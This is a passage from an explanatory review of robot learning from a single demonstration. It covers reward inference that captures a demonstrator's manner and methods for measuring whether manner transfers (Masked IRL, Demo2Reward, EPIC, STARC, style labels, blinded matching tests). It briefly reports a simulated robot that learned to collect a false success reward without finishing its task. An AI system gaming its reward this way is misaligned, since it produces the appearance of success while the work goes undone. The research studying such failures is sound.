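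In the earlier arc example, the open door and the arc each had a weight of 0.40 after one demonstration. If the instruction is "open the door" and the mask leaves out the arc, the noise changes the reward by half the arc's weight on average. The arc's weight falls to 0.20 with λ at 0.5 and to zero with λ at 1, while the door's weight stays the same. An engineer could get much the same result with a narrow prior on the arc, but here the demonstrator's instruction determines which weight shrinks.

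A simpler method would set every irrelevant number to zero before it reaches the reward network. Hwang and colleagues found that this worked well with correct masks but poorly with the language model's masks, because masking a relevant number by mistake deletes information that the reward depends on. With the penalty, the network can still use a wrongly masked number if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence for it.

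#### Handing over a mug

The test task was to carry a coffee mug from one place to another near a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers describing the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of everything else. Each simulated user could seek, avoid or ignore each of five features: the distance to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. This gives 242 possible preferences. The mug has to arrive in every case, so these preferences are all about manner. The instruction specifies which part of the manner the robot should keep.

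Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. With ten demonstrations for each preference, the method matched or outperformed a network that received the instruction without a mask. That network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

They also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, who guided a real robot arm by hand according to 50 preferences. They measured *regret*, the amount of true reward lost by choosing the trajectory that the learned reward rates highest. Compared with the network without a mask, regret was 59.4 per cent lower with correct masks and 44.8 per cent lower with masks from the language model. Even imperfect masks therefore reduce regret substantially, though mistakes in them make the reduction smaller.

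#### When the instruction is vague

People often say only "stay away" or "table". In that case, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and tries to explain the difference. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model clarifies the instruction to "Stay away from the table".

The language model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. Masks from the clarified instructions scored 0.78, compared with 0.67 for vague instructions and 0.88 for clear ones, on a standard measure that combines missed and wrongly included components and has a maximum of 1. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the components the language model marked as relevant were irrelevant.

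Comparing the demonstration with a shortest path assumes that a detour has a purpose. The language model is prompted to explain the detour in terms of the visible objects, so the prompt doesn't call for an answer like "this person always moves like that". If the cabinet demonstrator takes a detour because of a stiff elbow and the instruction is "be careful", the language model might well conclude that the robot should avoid the pot.

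Even with the correct mask for "keep clear of the pot", a single video fits both a reward for distance from the pot and a reward for following the old path, the same ambiguity that arose with a separate style reward. Hwang and colleagues reduce this problem by using 20 arrangements of the objects and pooling demonstrations across preferences. In the main simulation, they trained the network on 40 preferences with ten demonstrations each, or 400 in all, before fine-tuning it on new preferences. On the real robot, they tested preferences outside the training set without any fine-tuning. A trained network might therefore need little or no demonstration of a new preference, but Hwang and colleagues have not shown that one demonstration and one sentence are enough to train one from scratch.

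### Labelling when the task is complete

The demonstrator can also mark the moment in the video when the task is complete. In the cabinet video, every frame of the wide swing comes before that moment and gets the label "not yet". A reward that treated the swing as success would contradict those labels, so even one labelled video shows that the swing alone is not the goal.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to improve a reward from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text. Given five frames from an attempt and a written description of the task, the model outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. With a plain description, it often output 1 too early. In one simulated task, the robot learned to collect this false reward without ever completing the task.

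Their method, Demo2Reward, keeps the model fixed and rewrites the description. It starts with three labelled demonstrations in simulation, or ten on a real robot, and cuts them into clips that end at different moments. A second vision-language model sees a successful demonstration, the current description and some clips that the first model misjudged, and proposes a new description. The software keeps the new one if it improves the score

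TNR + 0.01 · TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the first model correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of completed ones that it correctly accepts. The small factor makes false successes far more costly than missed ones. The software repeats this 100 times in each of ten separate runs and uses the best description.

For a task in which the robot puts a can in a bin, the new description reduced the share of unfinished clips that the model wrongly accepted as successes from 26.1 per cent to zero. But the model also accepted fewer of the completed clips, 68.8 per cent instead of all of them. For fitting a square nut on a peg, it accepted only 6.7 per cent of the completed clips, down from 33.3 per cent. Robots nevertheless learned better from the new descriptions. On four Meta-World tasks, success rates rose by up to 40 per cent compared with the original wording. On a real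 robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the new description worked about as well as a hand-written success test.

Some of the descriptions explicitly exclude manner. The one for placing a nut on a peg includes an instruction to ignore motion and rotation and judge only the final alignment. But Gumbsch and colleagues had already ruled out most manner by instructing the second model to avoid criteria based on exact trajectories.

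The labels can't exclude anything that appears only at the moment of success. Two of the descriptions for closing a box also require the box to be off the table, which isn't part of the original task. If a demonstrator's wrist is always twisted when the door opens, a description could likewise include the twist as a condition of success.

Gumbsch and colleagues also compared their method with RoboCLIP and found that RoboCLIP's raw scores for different successful videos of the same Meta-World task varied by a factor of up to about a thousand. A difference in score between a wide swing and a straight reach could therefore have little to do with which one looks more like the demonstration. The researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, but robots trained on them still didn't solve the tasks.

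### Comparing two successful performances

Suppose the robot opens the cabinet with a straight reach and asks the demonstrator which performance they prefer, that one or the original. Both open the door, so the answer can only be about manner. In the toy model, with w_g as the door's weight and w_a as the arc's, a person who chooses noisily according to reward prefers the wide swing with probability

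exp(w_g + w_a) / [exp(w_g + w_a) + exp(w_g)] = sigmoid(w_a)

The door's weight cancels out. The next table combines one demonstration, a wide swing that opens the door, with one comparison, under the same prior as before.

| Answer to one comparison | Door weight | Arc weight |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Prefers opening with a straight reach to opening with an arc | 0.40 | 0 |
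| Prefers opening with an arc to opening with a straight reach | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Prefers opening with a straight reach to an arc that leaves the door shut | 0.69 | 0.11 |

One answer favouring the straight reach cancels the demonstration's evidence for the arc. The comparison in the last row breaks the tie between the door and the arc, but most people could predict the answer, so it mainly gives the robot information an engineer could have supplied. Asking the demonstrator to choose between two successful performances is more useful because the engineer may not know the answer in advance.

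The question should also allow the answer "either is fine". Someone with no preference who has to choose will pick at random, and the robot could mistake that single answer for a preference. If the demonstrator accepts both, the cautious learner that Joshi and colleagues describe can discard the candidate reward that accepts only arcs.

Comparisons are easy to give but carry little information. Hwang and colleagues note that each one provides at most one bit, and that learning a whole reward this way often takes thousands. For the cabinet, the robot needs far fewer if it already knows that the arc is in question. But performances can also differ in speed, grip and angle of approach, and if two differ in all of these at once, a comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. The robot needs pairs that differ in only one feature, so it has to be able to vary that feature without changing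 the others.

A correction can be more informative than a choice between finished performances. If the demonstrator pushes the arm aside during a straight reach, the robot learns both that they prefer the new path and where the old one became unacceptable. A push just before the pot suggests a concern about the pot, while a push at the start suggests a preference about the whole movement. Letting the straight reach finish is some evidence that the demonstrator doesn't mind it, though they may have been too slow to stop it.

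## How to measure whether manner was transferred

Manner is everything that can change while the task still succeeds, so a success rate can't detect it. Two robot arms that each open a cabinet in ten out of ten trials have the same success rate, even if one swings wide and the other reaches straight. An arm that copies the demonstrator's swing perfectly but always misses the handle scores zero. Yet *Learning to Evaluate Autonomous Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes coarse success rates as one of the main ways researchers have judged imitation, along with checks of how closely the robot's joints follow the demonstrator's movements.

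Watching the trained robot is better, but it tests the policy, and the reward can be better or worse than the policy suggests. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good reward can look bad because training failed to maximise it. A bad reward can also produce the right behaviour. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot correctly goes to A, so nobody notices the mistake until A becomes unreachable and the robot chooses C. Each sense of transfer therefore needs its own test.

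### Scoring four recordings

An engineer can test the reward without training a robot. The engineer records the arm opening the door with the demonstrator's wide swing, opening it with a straight reach, swinging wide but leaving the door shut, and reaching straight but leaving it shut. The engineer then scores all four recordings with the learned reward. The *goal effect* is the average score of the two successes minus the average of the two failures. The *manner effect* is the average score of the two wide swings minus the average of the two straight reaches.

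The table applies this test to three rewards from earlier examples and to an invented reward that scores whole videos, as RoboCLIP's does.

| Reward | Open, wide | Open, straight | Shut, wide | Shut, straight | Goal effect | Manner effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy model after one demonstration | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
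| Optimal transport over four frames | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Invented video reward | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.325 |

For the invented video reward, successes average 0.75 and failures 0.575, a goal effect of 0.175. Wide swings average 0.825 and straight reaches 0.50, a manner effect of 0.325. Manner affects this reward nearly twice as much as the goal does, so a failure in the demonstrator's manner (0.75) outscores a success in another manner (0.60). An engineer who tested only the two wide swings would see the success score higher and might conclude that the reward had captured the goal.

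The sizes of the effects can be compared only within a row, because each reward has its own scale. They also need to be compared with the ordinary variation between recordings of the same kind. Gumbsch and colleagues found that RoboCLIP's raw scores vary greatly between successful videos of one task, so one recording of each kind would show almost nothing. The engineer therefore needs many recordings of each kind, all with the same camera, lighting and length.

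The recordings should also start in the same state, and those with the same outcome should end in the same state. Potential shaping then can't create a false manner effect. It can still distort the goal effect, because recordings with different outcomes end in different states, such as an open door and a shut door.

An easier check is to disturb one part of the state and see whether the reward changes, as Hwang and colleagues do with random noise when they train Masked IRL. But noise can put the arm in positions that no real movement would produce, while the four recordings show complete performances.

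Recent work has run parts of this test. *EVA* (2026) tests a reward for computer-generated videos of robots. The paper compares videos with and without visible faults in the robot's movement, and separately compares successful and failed videos, using ten videos per group on each of three tasks. The better group generally scored higher in both comparisons. Because the comparisons were separate, they can't show whether a well-executed failure would outscore a clumsy success. *Robometer* (2026) measures a reward model's sensitivity to the goal by testing whether it can detect failure in 100 recordings of a real robot arm, 30 successful and 70 failed.

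*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) comes closer to addressing the case where a robot moves in the right manner but fails at the task. In one of its examples, a robot told to wipe up a stain sweeps a rag across the table but leaves the stain. A score based on motion, or on resemblance to successful videos, would still rise. The benchmark contains 1,117 videos of real robots, with each final state graded as no, partial or full success. Those grades would help fill the two failure columns of the table, but the engineer would still need examples of success in deliberately different manners. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a reward learned from one demonstration on every combination of success and manner.

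### Measuring the distance between rewards

Four recordings test a reward at only a few points. Gleave and colleagues propose a way to compare two whole reward functions, called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins by removing any potential shaping from each reward R:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

Here A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn at random. If shaping adds a bonus for arriving in state s′, it takes the same amount away on leaving s′, and the terms inside the average use this to cancel it. The distance between the two rewards is then

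D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of movements, known as the *coverage distribution*. A distance of 0 means that the rewards agree apart from shaping and scale, 0.71 means that they are uncorrelated, and 1 means that they are opposites.

An engineer could test for manner by writing two reference rewards, one for the open door and one for the open door plus the arc, and checking which is closer to the learned reward. The result depends heavily on the coverage distribution. Suppose, in another invented example, that the learned reward gives 1 for the door being open and 1 for the gripper being on the arc. If each is true in half of the sampled states, independently of the other, the learned reward's distance from the door-only reward is 0.38. If the gripper is on the arc in only one sampled state in a hundred, the distance falls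 to 0.10. An engineer who sampled mostly straight reaches would therefore conclude that the same learned reward contained little besides the goal.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. In their maze, a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except that it is higher at a spot far from the usual routes. Its measured distance from the true reward was 0.017 when they sampled random movements, 0.00005 when they sampled an expert's, and 0.397 when they sampled a mixture of the two, which strayed more widely. The expert's movements were the worst of the three samples for finding the error, so a sample for testing manner has to include many ways of opening the door that the demonstrator did not use.

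The maze also shows why a policy's good performance is weak evidence that its learned reward is right. Gleave and colleagues used AIRL to learn two rewards, whose distances from the true reward were 0.57 and 0.78 under random sampling. The policies trained alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, so the original policies' scores had hidden the rewards' flaws.

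EPIC can handle some rewards based on embeddings. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it to compare a reward from CLIP, the image-and-caption network, with a reward for reaching the goal. EPIC is harder to apply to RoboCLIP's reward, which depends on the whole video rather than a single step. For such rewards, the engineer can apply the same distance formula to the total scores of complete performances. Gleave and colleagues use this simpler measure as a baseline. For the four scores of the invented video reward, the distance is 0.51 from a reward for the open door alone and 0.25 from a reward for the arc alone. The shorter distance to the arc reward agrees with the video reward's larger manner effect.

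#### Taking account of what the arm can do

EPIC's definition doesn't use the dynamics of any particular environment. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that a distance between rewards should take the dynamics into account, and prove that EPIC gives no general limit on how much true reward a robot could lose by following the wrong reward. Their family of measures, STARC (standardised reward comparison), does give such a limit. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank every policy in the same order. As the distance grows, so do the upper and lower limits on how much reward the robot could lose in the worst case.

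The dynamics used to compute the STARC distance matter because a robot's body can make a reward that includes manner indistinguishable from one that doesn't. Suppose the stiff arm can open the door only by swinging wide, and always opens it after swinging. A reward for opening the door and a reward that adds 0.2 for the arc then rank all the arm's policies identically, so their STARC distance is zero. For the flexible arm, the first reward favours the straight reach and the second favours the swing, so the distance is above zero. To find out whether manner would persist in a new arm, the engineer should compute the distance with that arm's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the new environment's dynamics whenever a robot will work in a different environment from the one it trained in.

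In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the reward that a robot lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are much less reliable when movement is continuous. On a simulated reaching arm, two rewards that differed only by shaping had an estimated distance of about 0.90 instead of zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, smaller target and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order was right, but an error of 0.90 could easily hide a modest preference for an arc.

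Both measures also need a reference reward, and nobody has the real demonstrator's reward. The engineer can only test whether the learned reward resembles the one they wrote for "open the door and swing wide." If the learned reward instead favors a twist of the wrist, it will be some distance from both references, but the distances won't show why.

### Comparing the robot with its demonstrator

Researchers can test the policy by measuring how far the robot's behaviour is from the demonstrator's. Dadashi and colleagues used an optimal-transport reward to train a humanoid to run from one demonstration. They recommend reporting this distance because researchers can compute it without knowing the true reward. But the distances they tracked during training came from agents given 11 demonstrations, and the humanoid's task score doesn't show whether it learned the demonstrator's way of running.

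The distance also depends on how it weights each part of the body. Dadashi and colleagues divide each difference by how much that quantity varies in the expert's demonstrations. Suppose a demonstrator's wrist angle varies by two degrees and the gripper's position by 20 centimetres. A wrist held ten degrees off then counts as five units away, while a gripper 20 centimetres off the path counts as one. With a single demonstration, the quantities that the demonstrator happened to hold steady dominate the measure. When Dadashi and colleagues removed this weighting from their reward, performance fell significantly on all but one task.

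They also trained a simulated hand to open a door, using images from 25 human demonstrations, and reported both the success rate and the distance to the demonstrations. The agent learned to open the door consistently. But an open door makes the agent's images more like the expert's, so a smaller distance could mean that the agent had copied the goal, the manner or both.

An engineer can reduce this problem by measuring only successful attempts and adding two comparisons. The first is the distance between two recordings of the same demonstrator, which shows how much that person's manner normally varies. The second is the robot's distance from another person who opened the same door differently. If the robot is no closer to its own demonstrator than to the other person, it has probably learned little that was specific to that demonstrator. *HuMBLE* (2026), which teaches humanoid robots to walk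 from human motion, uses accuracy in reproducing its reference recordings as a proxy for consistent style. Without a second style for comparison, high accuracy could partly reflect what all walking has in common.

#### Writing a program to recognise the manner

A more direct measure is a short program that checks for that manner. Zhan, Tseng and colleagues call such programs *labelling functions* in *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency*. One of theirs checks whether a basketball player finishes more than a set distance from the starting point. For the cabinet, the program could find the gripper's greatest distance from the straight line to the handle and label the attempt "wide" if that distance exceeded 15 centimetres.

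*Style-consistency* is the share of a policy's attempts that receive the label specified for them. Zhan and colleagues trained policies on recordings of professional basketball players and of a simulated running animal called Cheetah, then tested them on 4,000 basketball attempts and 500 Cheetah attempts.

| Test | Their method | Best comparison method | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
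| Basketball, one style with three levels | 81 to 97% | 72 to 86% | About 33% |
| Cheetah, one style with two levels | 77 to 80% | 60 to 70% | About 50% |
| Basketball, five styles at once | 75% | 37% | Not reported |

The Cheetah results are less impressive than they look, because a policy that ignored the instruction would be right about half the time. The last row shows that matching several aspects of manner at once is much harder than matching one. Training also rewarded these policies for producing the right labels, so a fair test of an inferred reward would use labels that were not used to train it.

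A label for a whole attempt can miss manner that appears only briefly. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driver who overtakes on the left or the right, which the miles of ordinary driving beforehand hardly reveal. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, therefore label each moment by the movement around it, and measure the share of moments with the requested label:

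alignment = (1/T) · Σₜ 1[label at time t = requested label]

T is the number of moments, and the bracket is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. On the hardest of their humanoid data sets, their method reached 83.5 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for the best earlier method and 33.3 per cent for a cloned policy that received no instruction about style. The cloned policy is a baseline for how much of a style appears without instruction. They report task performance separately because some styles make the task harder. A crawling robot, for example, can't go as fast as a running one.

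These methods learn from large collections of recordings, so we can't tell from their results what one demonstration can transfer. The same measurement would work just as well on a robot trained from one video. But it detects only what someone chose to measure, so a program that measures the arc will miss the twirl of the wrist in a trick shot.

### Matching robots to demonstrations without knowing the answer

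People can notice habits that nobody thought to program. Sontakke and colleagues found RoboCLIP's copied movements by eye, but they knew which demonstration each arm had learned from, and someone who expects an arc may see one in any curved path. A blinded test avoids this bias by not telling viewers which demonstration each arm learned from.

The engineer starts with two demonstrations, A and B, that open the same cabinet in different ways. Ten policies train on each, with a different random seed every time. A judge who doesn't know which is which then watches one video of each of the 20 policies, in random order, and decides whether it came from A or B. The probability of getting at least 15 right by guessing is

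P(15 or more) = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k policies out of 20.

The judge must not know that there are ten of each. A judge who knew would probably give ten answers of each kind, so each mistake about A would cause a mistake about B. The number of correct answers would then always be even, and the judge would need at least 16, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.012. Adding more judges makes the verdict on each video more reliable, but with five judges the sample is still 20 policies, not 100.

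Manner should be the only clue in the videos to which demonstration a policy was trained on. If demonstration A was filmed in brighter light, the judges should see every policy in the same light. If policies trained on A fail more often, a judge could use the failures to identify them, so the engineer should show only successes or an equal number of failures from each group. The engineer should also decide in advance how to pick each policy's video. It also helps to include fresh recordings of the two demonstrators, because if the judges can't tell those apart, their failure to tell the robots apart doesn't show that manner wasn't transferred.

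Even 20 correct answers out of 20 would support a claim about only one pair of demonstrations, because the 20 policies, though trained separately, all depend on the same two videos. Video A might contain a huge arc that any reward would capture, while another pair might differ only in how firmly the gripper holds the handle. The judges could also be recognising an accidental difference between the two videos, such as the arm's starting position.

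A general claim requires many pairs, each counted as one result. If the robots carried no trace of their demonstrators, the probability that the judges would be right more than half the time on at least seven of eight pairs would be at most 0.035. To claim that a *person's* manner transfers, rather than whatever was in one video, the engineer would also need several recordings of each person, so that the judges could match each robot to a recording it had not learned from.

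No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this matching test for a reward learned from one demonstration, but some have asked people related questions. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 participants judged how human a robot's learned movements looked, but a robot could look human without resembling any particular person. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) shows people videos of four policies in random order, much as a matching test would. But it tells them not to prefer a movement merely for looking closer to a particular motion once it meets the task's requirements. This instruction makes sense for judging whether the robot did as it was told, and it deliberately excludes resemblance to a demonstrator.

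### Changing the scene, the body and the cost

A robot can match the demonstrator's manner in the original kitchen but not elsewhere. It might also have moved that way without any demonstration. To tell these possibilities apart, the engineer needs a control robot with the same body and training procedure, rewarded only for getting the door open.

In the following invented results, ten robots of each kind try to open the cabinet.

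| Arm | Learned from the video, swung wide | Control, swung wide |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff elbow | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Flexible elbow | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The stiff elbow makes nearly every robot swing, so the demonstration appears to have made no difference. The video's effect on the movement shows only with the flexible arm. The comparison works only if the control learns to open the door, and a reward for the final result alone may not be enough to teach it, as Lum and colleagues found with the plate. In that case, the engineer could give both groups the same extra help, such as starting positions near the handle.

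To test whether the *reward* carries the manner to a new body, the engineer should freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. The old policy could fail on the new arm simply because the motors respond differently, so running it there would not test the reward. Gleave and colleagues' maze results show that the extra training is necessary. The researchers also moved the wall so that the old route ran into it, and trained new policies there. Policies trained on rewards close to the true one still performed well, while those trained on the two AIRL rewards did badly. This tested the goal, but an engineer could test manner the same way by also measuring the shape of the route.

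Changing the scene can show what manner the robot has learned. For example, moving the pot would show whether the robot learned to keep clear of it or only to follow the old path. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) comes close to this test. It applies the style from a short recording of a person to different movements, which a humanoid robot then performs. Different recordings produced visibly different gait rhythms, postures and arm movements. One short recording can therefore contain a reusable style, but the paper does not show that a learned reward would capture it, because the system generates a reference motion for the robot to follow instead of inferring a reward from the recording.

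The engineer can also penalize the demonstrator's manner. In the flexible-arm example, swinging wide lowers the task reward by 0.09. The engineer could increase that loss in small steps, for instance by subtracting from the learned reward a penalty for each extra centimetre of travel, and retrain the arm at each step. If the robot swings wide only because training found that path first, it should switch to the straight reach at a small penalty. If the learned reward favours the arc, the robot will keep swinging wide until the loss exceeds the reward it gets for the arc, so the loss at which it switches measures how strongly the learned reward favours the arc.
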